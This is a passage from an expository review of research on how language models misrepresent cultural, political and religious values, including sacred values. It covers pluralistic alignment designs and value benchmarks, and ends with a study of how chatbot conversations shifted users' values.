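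A correlation across many topics can hide even more, because it can be high when a model misses every difference between countries. Suppose people in two countries rate how justifiable three things are, on a scale from 1 to 10. Bribery gets 1 in one country and 2 in the other, divorce gets 5 and 3, and contraception gets 8 and 6. A model that gives both countries the same ratings, 1.5, 4 and 7, has a correlation of 0.93 with the survey. The correlation is high because the model, like people in both countries, rates bribery lowest and contraception highest.

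*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that telling a model which country to answer for reduced bias for 71–81% of the 107 countries evaluated, but not for the rest.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, looked directly at the distances between countries. They asked a model for civic and moral judgements in several languages and compared its answers with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's answers did vary with the language, but the variation did not reproduce the real differences between nations. The distortion depended on the topic:

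| Topic | What happened to the differences between countries |
|---|---|
| Breaking civic rules | Almost disappeared, with strict answers everywhere |
| Personal and bioethical questions | Answers gathered around values typical of rich Western democracies |
| Public and social order | Answers moved consistently in one direction, particularly outside the West |
| Political violence | Answers became more spread out |

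The same model can compress, shift or exaggerate groups' moral views, depending on the subject. The compression on bioethical questions is the most relevant to sacred values, since people often hold absolute views about the beginning and end of life. A hospital that asked a model how families from different countries regard organ donation might get the views of a Western family for all of them. The errors on civic rules would matter less, since hardly anyone defends cheating.

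It is less clear whether the errors Zewail and colleagues found make countries look more alike. Suppose Moroccans really score 4.2 on purity and Australians 3.0. Estimates of 3.7 and 3.2 would shrink the gap from 1.2 points to 0.5. But if both countries really scored 3.5, an estimate that was too low for Morocco and too high for Australia would create a false gap. In an interview with Sales (2025), Zewail described a kind of cultural blindness in which models treat everyone as having "the same level of endorsement for moral values", which suggests that the errors shrink gaps more often than they create them.

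### Liberals and conservatives

With political groups, models tend to err in the other direction. So do people, which makes it important to have a human baseline.

In one study, 2,212 people in the United States filled in the moral foundations questionnaire, either with their own answers or as a typical liberal or conservative would. In their own answers, liberals on average put more weight on compassion and fairness, and conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity. Participants across the political spectrum knew about these differences but overestimated their size.

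Other researchers asked language models to predict the positions of political parties. The models could imitate some positions, but they often exaggerated them more than human survey respondents did. The researchers explained this with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a group by what sets it apart instead of by what most of its members are like. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals think that nobody should ever move a burial ground. Someone who relies on the shortcut might guess 80% and 20%. That guess is right that more conservatives than liberals hold this view, but it widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 60 and leaves out half of the liberals who hold it.

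Prompts based on techniques that help people resist the shortcut also made the models' answers less exaggerated. This suggests that the exaggeration isn't a fixed feature of how a model represents a party.

Researchers don't yet know why models would understate differences between countries and exaggerate those between parties. One possible reason is that Americans write a great deal about liberals and conservatives, mostly emphasizing how they differ. Much less text compares Moroccans with Australians, so a model may fall back on whatever is most familiar from its training text. If so, a model could make either error about the burial ground. It might exaggerate the differences between developers and descendants if the dispute had made national news as a fight between them, or give a description that would fit any group of residents if nobody had written about it.

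Exaggeration misrepresents a sacred value when it presents some members' refusal to compromise as the whole group's. In the survey by Ginges and colleagues, fewer than half of the settlers regarded the land as non-negotiable. A mediator who believed that all of them did might never propose a deal that the others would accept. The party studies compared positions and degrees of concern rather than refusals, so they can show that a model overstates how much conservatives value purity, but not whether it also overstates how many would turn down money.

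### When religion goes unmentioned

Most of the studies so far asked models to describe a group, but people more often ask about their own lives without saying which group they belong to. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention religion when answering such questions.

The researchers collected 343 questions, most from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest from the researchers themselves and partner organizations, including faith communities. None was directly about religion. Typical questions were how to save a marriage after infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other. A representative sample of 1,125 American adults rated whether they would expect some religious content in the answers. The researchers then chose the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did,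 and put them to 27 models without any other instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded the answers and gave full credit for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives figures for three of the topics, from tests in May 2026 that included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 and Gemini 3.1:

| Topic | Ratings that expected religion | Answers that mentioned it |
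|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Wingate and colleagues say that models brought up religion more readily on abstract questions about death, truth and the meaning of life than on practical problems such as addiction or a failing marriage. They think it should be the reverse, because many believers rely on religion most when they face practical problems.

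The researchers picked these 150 questions, 44% of the original pool, for their gaps, so the gaps are larger than a random set of questions would have produced. If the gap were 40 percentage points on all 150 and zero on the other 193, the average for the whole pool would be about 17 points, which is still sizeable but less than half the gap on the selected questions.

There is also no particular reason for the two columns to match, since one is a share of people's ratings and the other is a share of models' answers. If 59% of people expect religion in an answer about grief, a model that followed the majority would mention it every time. On a question where only 45% expect it, the same model would never mention it, and by that standard a rate of 5% would be close to ideal. The figures for grief and family life are therefore stronger evidence of omission than the figure for ethics, even though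 the gap for ethics is about as wide.

On the other hand, the marking was generous because it counted meditation as a religious practice. An answer could apparently earn full credit by suggesting ten minutes of quiet breathing and calling it meditation. The researchers had noticed in informal trials that models often recommend meditation but rarely prayer, so a stricter rule would probably have lowered the scores further.

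Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. They do not accuse the models of hostility to religion, but suspect that training favours therapeutic or procedural advice without anybody having decided that it should. They also accept that developers have reason to worry about seeming to preach. A model can avoid this by asking whether the person has a faith, or by including a priest or an imam in a list of people to talk to.

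Of the three errors, omission has the clearest connection to sacred values. Someone who asks a model whether to end an affair may have made her marriage vows before God. An answer that covers only her happiness, her children and the risk to her job treats the choice as one between ordinary goods and omits the value she would refuse to trade. She knows about her vows and can mention them in her next message. But if the county's planner asks how to reduce opposition to a new road and the answer leaves out the possibility that the land is sacred to someone, the planner may not know that anything is missing.

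### Mentioning a religion and knowing it

A model could pass the test for omission and still get a religion wrong, because a single mention of prayer earns full marks. To measure accuracy, researchers have to ask about the content of a faith. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites an Islamic law benchmark covering seven schools of jurisprudence and 1,200 years of texts. The best model answered 68% of it correctly, and 21% of its answers contained invented material. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites a Catholic case study in which models turned distinct theological claims into general perspectives that believers of many kinds could share.

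Descriptions that vague leave out the claims a group would defend. A model might describe the Mass as a source of comfort and community for Catholics, which is true for many of them, but singing in a choir gives people the same things. The description omits the belief that Christ is present in the bread and wine, which explains why a Catholic might be horrified by what an outsider would see as dropping a wafer. It is accurate enough about average attitudes, but it doesn't indicate what Catholics would refuse to do.

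Treating religions equally can cause a similar problem. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) had models advise someone considering leaving one religion for another, then swapped the two religions. The models were consistently more positive about some moves than about the reverse. Axios describes this as bias, for example in favour of Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism, and against Jehovah's Witnesses and atheism. The paper does not judge this to be bias, because religions differ in how open they are to newcomers, how much they demand of members and whether they allow members to hold other beliefs as well.

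Its caution makes sense, because leaving a religion may be a private matter in one tradition, but in another it may mean betraying a sacred commitment and losing one's family. Identical advice in both cases would be symmetrical but would leave out what the person could lose. The preferences in the results would still be hard to defend if they reflected only how favourably people write about each religion online.

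### A quotation in an email signature

Models can also remove a value that the user has expressed in a text. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 100 American crowdworkers on 30 everyday tasks, none of which openly raised a moral question. One task was to copyedit an email to make it more professional, and the researchers checked whether the edited version kept a quotation from the Quran in the signature.

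Each model did every job 100 times in August and September 2024. In all 30 jobs, including the email, at least one model's choices differed significantly from the crowdworkers', and in 21 jobs all six models' choices did. The models also differed from one another in 27 jobs. Whether a quotation is kept may therefore depend on which assistant the sender uses.

An editor who deletes the quotation may have nothing against Islam, since many people think a professional email should contain no scripture, and the instructions asked for professionalism. It is also unclear whether the crowdworkers' choices are the right standard, since most of them would not have written such a signature. The sender is the person to ask, because she may regard the verse as decoration she can drop for a job application, or as something she would never remove to please an employer. A model that deletes the verse without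 comment treats it as decoration. If the model left it in and pointed out that some readers might find it unusual, she could decide for herself.

Summaries carry the same risk. An older study reported that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, changed the values in some of the texts that researchers asked it to summarise. The study's age makes it weak evidence about current models, but the county planner may well have a model condense forty letters of objection into one page. If the families write that nobody may disturb the dead and the model reduces this to residents being concerned about heritage, the summary will sound accurate but misstate their objection. They could spot the change at once if the planner showed them the page before using it.

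### Averages and refusals

Surveys of moral foundations and national values mostly report averages, and a model could estimate every average perfectly without identifying what anyone holds sacred. Two villages could both average 3 out of 5 on purity, one because everyone rates it 3 and the other because half the people rate it 1 and half rate it 5. Building a road through a shrine would cause mild annoyance in the first village but might cause a riot in the second.

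Knowing how many people gave a 5 would help, but people can strongly agree with a statement and still be willing to trade what it describes for something else. A father may strongly agree that families should eat together and still work late every Thursday for the overtime. The Iranian surveys showed that even knowing people absolutely refuse to trade isn't enough to predict how they will react to an offer.

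The errors in the averages therefore bear on sacred values only indirectly. A model that underestimates a country's concern with purity may lead a company to treat a religious objection there as a minor preference and offer compensation. If a model overstates a party's concern, it may make people who could be persuaded look immovable. Both seem likely, but they depend on models being wrong about people's refusals in the same direction as they are wrong about averages, which none of these studies tested.

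Researchers could test whether models represent sacred values accurately by asking them to predict refusals. A model would estimate what share of settlers would never give up land for any benefit, and how their anger would change if a deal included money or an apology. Because the results of the 2007 experiments may be in the training text, the researchers would need to survey people again, preferably about a dispute that had not yet made the news. A model could come close to the average attitude and still wrongly predict that money would calm everyone. That mistake would matter most to a negotiator, and the existing comparisons could not have revealed it.

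## Designs that keep several moral views apart

Any single account of what a group holds sacred will be wrong about some of its members. Advocates of pluralistic alignment say a system can keep several accounts and use whichever fits the request. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training treats disagreement between raters as noise around an average, when the disagreement is worth recording. Bao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that if people's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, developers should build systems that can represent the conflicts between values instead of trying to remove those conflicts.

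This answers one of the critics' complaints. In preference training, the view of the families at the burial ground was outweighed because a single reward was fitted to all the raters, most of whom did not share it. A system with separate accounts could describe the families' view accurately even if they made up only 1% of the raters. But the county can build only one road, so a planning tool that keeps five views apart still needs a rule for choosing a route. Pluralism is therefore more useful when a system describes a dispute or advises people than when it makes the decision.

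### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is wrong to move graves to build a road. In an imaginary county, half the people think it is acceptable if the descendants agree, 30% think it is acceptable whenever the public needs the road, and 20% think it is always wrong. The roadmap describes three forms of pluralism, and each would lead to a different reply.

A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers, so it would set out all three positions in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The roadmap counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

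A model with steerable pluralism answers from a view that someone has chosen, such as a religion, a culture or a school of philosophy. If the user asked for the view of people who think the dead must stay where they lie, the model would reply that moving the graves is wrong and explain why. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalization, in which a model adapts to one user's values, as steering.

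A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people asked it about the graves, about 50 would be told that moving them is acceptable with the descendants' consent, 30 that public need is enough to justify it, and 20 that moving them is always wrong.

Overton pluralism is the safest of the three for a planner who knows nothing about the dispute, but it depends on the level of support the developer requires for an answer to be included. If that level is 5% of residents, the model will leave out the families, who are 200 people with a view of their own. Without a threshold, it may give a crank's opinion the same space as everyone else's, which journalists call false balance. The roadmap suggests stating how much support each answer has. That would be honest, but a planner who reads that 1% of residents hold a view may take it as permission to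 ignore them.

A balanced list can also distort a value it reports. The sentence "Some residents care about leaving the dead undisturbed, while others care about shorter journeys" is true, but it makes the two concerns sound like the same kind of thing. The families would say that no amount of time saved could justify disturbing the dead. An Overton-pluralistic answer can convey this only if it describes how firmly people hold each value as well as what the value is.

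Steering avoids that problem because it doesn't place the views side by side. But the answer is only as accurate as the model's portrayal of the people who hold the chosen view, which may be unreliable. The roadmap warns that broad labels can oversimplify the people they describe. Steering also gives the user a good deal of power over the answer. A planner who wants the cheap route could ask for the view of someone who thinks public need is enough to justify the road, and receive a well-argued page in its favour.

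Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to try out a survey on a model before they pay for real participants. It would be a poor way to give advice, since two planners with the same question could get opposite answers by chance. It also shows how many people hold a view, but not how firmly they hold it. The 20% who call moving the graves wrong may include some who would accept it for a new school and others who would lie down in front of the diggers. Under the definition, a developer could instead ask people what they would refuse at any price and match the spread of those answers, but the surveys researchers use for this purpose mostly ask for opinions.

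### A list of values, rights and duties

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presented Kaleido, one of the first large attempts to build a pluralistic system. Given a situation, Kaleido lists the values, rights and duties that might matter and labels each as supporting the action, opposing it or potentially doing either. If the situation is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, it labels honesty as opposing the lie and the friend's well-being as supporting it.

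The researchers took 31,000 situations that people had typed into an earlier moral-advice program and had GPT-4 write relevant considerations for each, about 218,000 in all. They then trained smaller models, called Kaleido, on the results. To list the considerations for a situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, discards those it classifies as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates, which usually leaves about eight.

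Three raters unanimously approved 91% of the considerations in a sample from the training data. In 58% of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the largest Kaleido model's lists of considerations to GPT-4's, and in 71% they judged that Kaleido's lists covered more of what mattered. The researchers worried that a system built to find several sides would generate arguments for atrocities. They wrote 20 situations that they thought had only one reasonable side, and Kaleido produced no arguments for the bad actions or against the good ones.

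It is less clear whether the lists include what small groups care about. Crowdworkers asked to add missing considerations did so only 0.35% of the time. The researchers also recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds, with extra effort to reach marginalized groups, and found no significant differences between groups in how far they agreed with the considerations. But everyone in this second study lived in the United States, and the situations came from people trying out a website. People may also not notice when a list omits a concern outside their own experience, such as keeping promises made to dead ancestors.

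Kaleido's three categories are useful for sacred values. Kaleido defines duties as categorical reasons, which hold regardless of what a person wants and which other concerns do not easily override. That is close to how the families see their obligation. Listing a "duty to leave the dead undisturbed" therefore conveys this sense of obligation better than listing a "concern for heritage."

The distinction disappears when the system turns its list into a judgement. Kaleido's creators say that judging actions is not its main purpose, but they show how to do it with a sum,

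V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where a is the action, R(v|a) is how relevant the consideration v is to it, and V(v|a) is how far v supports or opposes it. Suppose the action is building over the graves, and supporting counts as +1 and opposing as −1. If the duty to the dead has a relevance of 0.95, shorter journeys 0.6 and lower public spending 0.7, the total is −0.95 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.35, and the system approves of the road.

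This is a slightly different fault from putting a price on the graves. Relevance is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and two fully relevant conveniences will always outweigh one duty. Saving a billion dollars counts no more than saving a million unless the larger amount makes the saving seem more relevant. The result depends on how many separate considerations the system lists on each side, and that number depends partly on arbitrary choices of wording.

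Users can inspect the sum and give a weight of zero to anything they want to ignore. Kaleido's output also gives some warning of conflicts, because its judgements were more evenly divided on situations that people had marked as ambiguous or controversial. The labels would let a designer apply the combined rule described earlier, with duties in place of sacred values, but the designer would still need a way to separate absolute duties from trivial ones. For example, Kaleido listed a "duty to express displeasure" for a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut them off.

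### Asking a model of each community

*Value Kaleidoscope* gets all its considerations from one source, whereas *Modular Pluralism* (2024) proposes drawing on several. The researchers trained six small models, each on text from one kind of community, and connected them to a larger general model. Three of the small models learned from news, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, and the other three learned from social media divided the same way.

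When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment on it. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on the form of pluralism the developer wants:

- for Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one reply;
- for steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the chosen view and answers on that basis;
- for distributional pluralism, it works out how likely each answer is in the light of each comment, and averages the results, with a weight for each community's share of the population.

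A developer can add a community later without retraining the large model, and the method works with commercial models whose inner workings are secret. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cheaper alternative in which one small model is trained to give several views by itself. This makes a summary unnecessary, but communities no longer have a separate model they could examine and correct.

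In the tests, Modular Pluralism beat ordinary models and models that were only told to reflect diverse values, which often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. On average, its replies covered 68.5% more of the values that Kaleido's data listed for a situation, but the starting point was low. With ChatGPT as the large model, the replies still reflected only about 29% of the listed values, rising to 38% with the addition of models trained on cultural norms from each continent. These figures come from an automatic check of meaning, which may have missed some values that a reader would recognize.

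A community's view can get lost in the summary. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments appeared in the final reply, while about a third of the reply's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. If the county added a model for the families, its comment might have roughly an even chance of reaching the planner. Neither left-leaning nor right-leaning comments were lost significantly more often. Comments from news models were lost more often than those from social media models, perhaps because comments in the style of social media are more distinctive.

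On American opinion surveys, the steerable version with ChatGPT matched a group's most common answer 56% of the time, a modest improvement on 53% for ChatGPT alone. But because the test counts only the most common answer, it rewards a model for ignoring disagreement within a group. A model could leave out the settlers who would never give up land and still score perfectly, because they were a minority in the survey by Ginges and colleagues.

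The distributional version has a different problem with small groups. Suppose the families make up 2% of the county, and 90% of them say that nobody should ever move a grave, compared with 20% of other residents. The weighted average is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20%, or 21.4%, so adding a perfect model of the families changes the county's figure by 1.4 percentage points. That figure is correct as a forecast of a referendum but almost useless as an account of whom the road would wrong.

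The researchers also tested the distributional version on moral dilemmas. For ambiguous ones, they treated a fifty-fifty split between two actions as the ideal. This rewards a model for avoiding overconfidence, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that settles a tragic trade-off by tossing a coin, which Chang thinks a hard choice does not permit.

When predicting national opinions, the method reduced the error by 25.8% for the United States but by only 9.3% for Nigeria, because the community models had learned mainly from American sources. Adding a model trained on African cultural norms improved the match with Nigerian and Kenyan surveys by several per cent and did little harm elsewhere, so the developers could correct one omission without starting again.

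### Who speaks for the community

It is less clear that a model trained on a continent's cultural norms represents a community in any sense its members would accept, since nobody in Nigeria, for example, chose the training text. The same is true of the six original models, whose communities are collections of newspapers and online forums. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that hateful fringe groups could also use the method to get their views represented, so somebody has to decide which communities qualify.

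Models built within a tradition have a more obvious source of authority. Magisterium AI, for example, answers questions about Catholicism from the documents of the Catholic Church. The Church has an official teaching body, so a developer can settle what counts as Catholic teaching on abortion without counting opinions on the internet. A believer who wants to know what her Church forbids is better off with such a model than with one that reports the range of views in a population, where absolute prohibitions appear as one opinion among several.

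Official teaching can still differ from what members hold sacred. Many Catholics use contraception, which their Church forbids. A model that answers from doctrine would therefore describe the teaching accurately but misrepresent a large share of Catholics, so it should not answer questions about what Catholics in a particular town would tolerate. Many traditions have no central authority, or have several that disagree, so choosing the model's source documents means taking sides.

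The families could use the idea on a small scale. Their association could write down what the burial ground means, which acts would desecrate it, and where members disagree about reburial, and the county could require its model to answer from that text. The families would then have approved the account of their views, but the model still could not consent to anything on their behalf.

### Giving people answers they can disagree about

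All these designs need data about how people's values differ, and ordinary preference training can fail to collect it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If raters must choose among four secular replies, their choices won't show which of them wanted a religious one, however carefully the developer selects the raters.

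To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. The analysis covered two scales on which earlier surveys had found broad differences in values around the world. One runs from secular and rational values to religion and tradition, and the other from self-expression to economic and physical security. For each request, participants saw a reply from either end of one scale, a balanced reply and a standard reply from a Llama model.

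People in every country varied widely, but when 21 models were given the same requests, their English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably broaden the values in their answers.

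To fix this, the researchers told one model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, instead of drawing four replies independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers then tested whether training could push a model towards either end of each scale. A model trained on the usual kind of data, even replies from 21 different models, was hardly better than the original. When the model was trained on the deliberately varied replies, a judge preferred it about 70–90% of the time.

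That judge was GPT-4o, which had also chosen the preferred replies for training. The result therefore shows that varied replies make a consistent preference easier to learn, but not that people with different values would be satisfied with the trained models. It also suggests that the models could already write a traditional reply but did so only when asked.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can see where raters disagree systematically. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

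The explanations matter most for sacred values, because ordinary preference data leave out the rater's reasons. The usual formula uses only the rater's choice, so whether the explanations affect the trained model depends on the developer. The scales are also much broader than sacred values. "Tradition" covers both someone who would die for a shrine and someone who likes church weddings. Asking which of four replies is best does not distinguish between them.

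### Interviews about what matters

A more ambitious approach is to ask people directly about their values and let them judge how those values fit together. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with 500 Americans chosen to match the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three requests a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of January 6 used.

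GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about the good that the rule protects, about choices in the participant's own life, or about someone they admired. The aim was to find out what the participant pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them for its own sake. GPT-4 summarized the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants got a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

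The next stage linked the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moved from living by one value to living by another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. In the paper's sense, a new value is wiser if it clarifies what was really important about the old value or balances the old value with other concerns. Two values were linked if most participants agreed that the person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 links.

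The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. It counts indirect support, so if some people judge card A wiser than card B, and others judge card D wiser than A, D benefits from both sets of judgements. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy", a card from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, rose to the top as more people took part. The card ranked slightly lower when the researchers counted only direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts.

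Participants' answers about abortion were less divided than the public debate. Some cards were about whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and others were about whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Supporters of either kind could accept the other as decent advice. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. People who had started with ideological statements felt represented as often as anyone else.

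These figures are impressive for a fifteen-minute exercise about abortion, but the agreement depends partly on how the paper defines a value. Klingefjord and colleagues count only personal criteria for choosing, and exclude slogans and ideological commitments such as being pro-life. They think many moral conflicts are illusory because opponents could share the values behind each other's slogans. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may instead regard the prohibition itself as her value, and advice about finding wise people to talk to as mere etiquette.

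The translation also affects claims that rest on belonging to a group. In comparing ways to guide the chatbot, the paper sets the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside the card about people with wisdom and life experience. The card keeps the concern for guidance but omits the religious authority that made the guidance binding. A believer may follow her bishop because of his office, even if he is young and has little life experience, while a sensible aunt would satisfy the card just as well.

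The rule for linking cards has a similar difficulty. Learning to balance two values makes a person wiser when both are open to compromise, as honesty and tact are, but weighing a sacred value against another can itself be a violation. If most participants judge that a character grew wiser by learning to weigh the graves against the needs of the living, the graph will rank the families' refusal as an earlier stage of moral development. Participants could reject the stories, but GPT-4 had written them to make the change seem wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the process is vulnerable to the model's biases.

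The researchers tested whether the cards apply to new situations by showing participants cards from the question they had chosen and from the other two. Participants endorsed both kinds almost equally often, at 38.2% and 38.3%. The researchers see this as evidence that the values generalize. It may also mean that the cards had become rather general, and that a value that fits abortion and unfinished homework equally well had lost what was particular to abortion.

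When a conflict remained after all this, the researchers left it out of the graph, which leaves the choice to the model. This happened about 4% of the time. The low figure could mean that few real conflicts exist, or that the interviews had already turned most of them into something else. For a mediator, the omitted 4% might be the most important part. A graph that kept these conflicts and marked them as unresolved would show her where to send people instead of giving her a recommendation.

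### Storing the reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader proposal whose main contributors also include Klingefjord and Lowe. It calls for "thick models of value", which store more than what people choose. Such models should separate values from passing tastes, social pressure and addiction. They should also represent shared norms and commitments, and contain enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in unforeseen situations.

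For the burial ground, a record of preferences would show that the families picked the detour. A written instruction might require the software to respect burial grounds. A thick model would record that the families owe the dead an undisturbed rest because of who lies there and what people promised them. It would also record that money cannot release anyone from this obligation, and that the families may agree to a reburial. With that information, software could handle cases such as the tree and the motorway, which a simple ban on digging gets wrong.

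Thick models fit sacred values better than any other design here, but they are also the least developed. Edelman and colleagues describe them as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and cite the values cards as an early example. They accept that a thick model limits what can count as a value, as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but leaves people free to choose their own values within those limits. These limits matter in the burial ground case because "Nobody may touch these graves" can look like a slogan to a designer who expects reasons, and some family members may have no further reason to give.

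### Sorting 140 statements

Designs like these need tests that show how a model ranks values against one another, because good answers may not reveal the ranking. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models on decisions made under different organizations' policies. In one area of work, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended reasoning.

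*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a Q-sort, a psychological method in which people sort statements into a fixed number of places. This version has 140 moral statements and nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. The top and bottom columns hold eight statements each and the middle one holds 28, so nobody can rank everything as important. A person who would give both loyalty and fairness five out of five on a questionnaire may have to rank one above the other.

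Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements, and their answers fell into three patterns, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Twelve models then ranked the same statements 20 times each. The researchers compared how the statements related to one another in the human patterns and in each model's rankings.

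The match between models and people was weak. GPT-5.1 scored highest on one measure, with 0.372, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the other, which compares the distances between statements, with 0.176. Newer models were not reliably closer to people than older ones.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the human structure comes from differences between groups of people, while a model's structure comes from variation in its rankings between runs. Two Qwen models received no score because they produced the same ranking every time, even though a model could in principle repeat a perfectly human ranking. Zheng and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the correlation between a model's average ranking and the closest human pattern. This correlation was low too, with a median of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332.

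Wording also affected the result. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at another. A model's ordering of its values is hard to determine if it changes with the phrasing of the request. The human sample is small, and the researchers present it as a reference for this set of statements, not as a standard of correct morality.

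A Q-sort comes closer to capturing sacred values than a list of ratings does, but ranking a value highly is different from refusing to trade it. The top column holds exactly eight statements, so someone with ten sacred values cannot fit them all, and someone with none must still fill it. The sort also does not show whether a person would give up any amount of a lower-ranked value for a little of a higher-ranked one. Researchers could test for refusals to trade by asking whether any benefit would be great enough for the person to give up what each of the top eight statements describes. They already ask people to explain those eight choices, so the extra question would not take much longer.

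### What developers tell their models to do

Developers of the best-known chatbots rely on written rules more than on any of these designs. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both call for even-handed treatment of contested moral and political questions. In practice, that mostly means Overton pluralism, so the models can produce a balanced list in which a duty the families regard as absolute becomes one consideration among several.

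Edelman and colleagues put the Model Spec and Constitutional AI in a category they call "values-as-text", because such documents describe values in ordinary language without defining precisely what a value is. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and to need constant patching. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues asked an older model, Claude 2.1, which principle in its constitution applied at each point of a conversation with a parent whose son refused his medication for attention problems. It chose a rule against appearing to give medical advice at one point, and a rule in favour of life, liberty and personal security at another. It is hard to see how the second rule would guide a reply to an overwhelmed parent.

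Asking the public to help write the rules does not necessarily make them clearer. In one experiment, people proposed principles, voted on them, and agreed on statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which both sides of a dispute over a burial ground would vote for.

Unlike scores and graphs, plain language can state a refusal directly. When a plan may affect something people hold sacred, a rule could require a model to say so before it compares costs, describe what those people refuse and why, and tell the user whom to ask. Such a rule would help a planner who had not thought to ask about the burial ground. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the two companies' rules, so if a model raised the matter unprompted, a specific instruction would probably not be the reason.

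## What happens when people use these systems for advice, planning and mediation

An oversimplified description of a value does the most harm when somebody acts on it. The county's planner might ignore a poor answer, or notice what is missing and call the families. Few researchers have followed people long enough to see what they do with such answers. Experiments on advice have measured people's values just before and just after a conversation with a model. Most of the evidence on planning and mediation is about what the tools produce, so their effect on decisions is largely inferred.

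### Advice that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for three people who had posted real dilemmas on Reddit. One had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but had a partner who liked their current city. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and had just signed a lease on a place two hours away.

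After each dilemma, participants rated short descriptions of people on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some descriptions expressed personal values such as freedom and achievement, others social values such as tradition and care for others. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating for social values from their average for personal values. Someone who averaged 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social values would score −0.4. The groups' scores started between −0.29 and −0.47, meaning they rated social values slightly higher.

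Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty people each talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Compared with that group, the people who had a conversation moved towards personal values:

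| Model | Shift in score | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These are small to medium effects, about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the groups no longer differed significantly.

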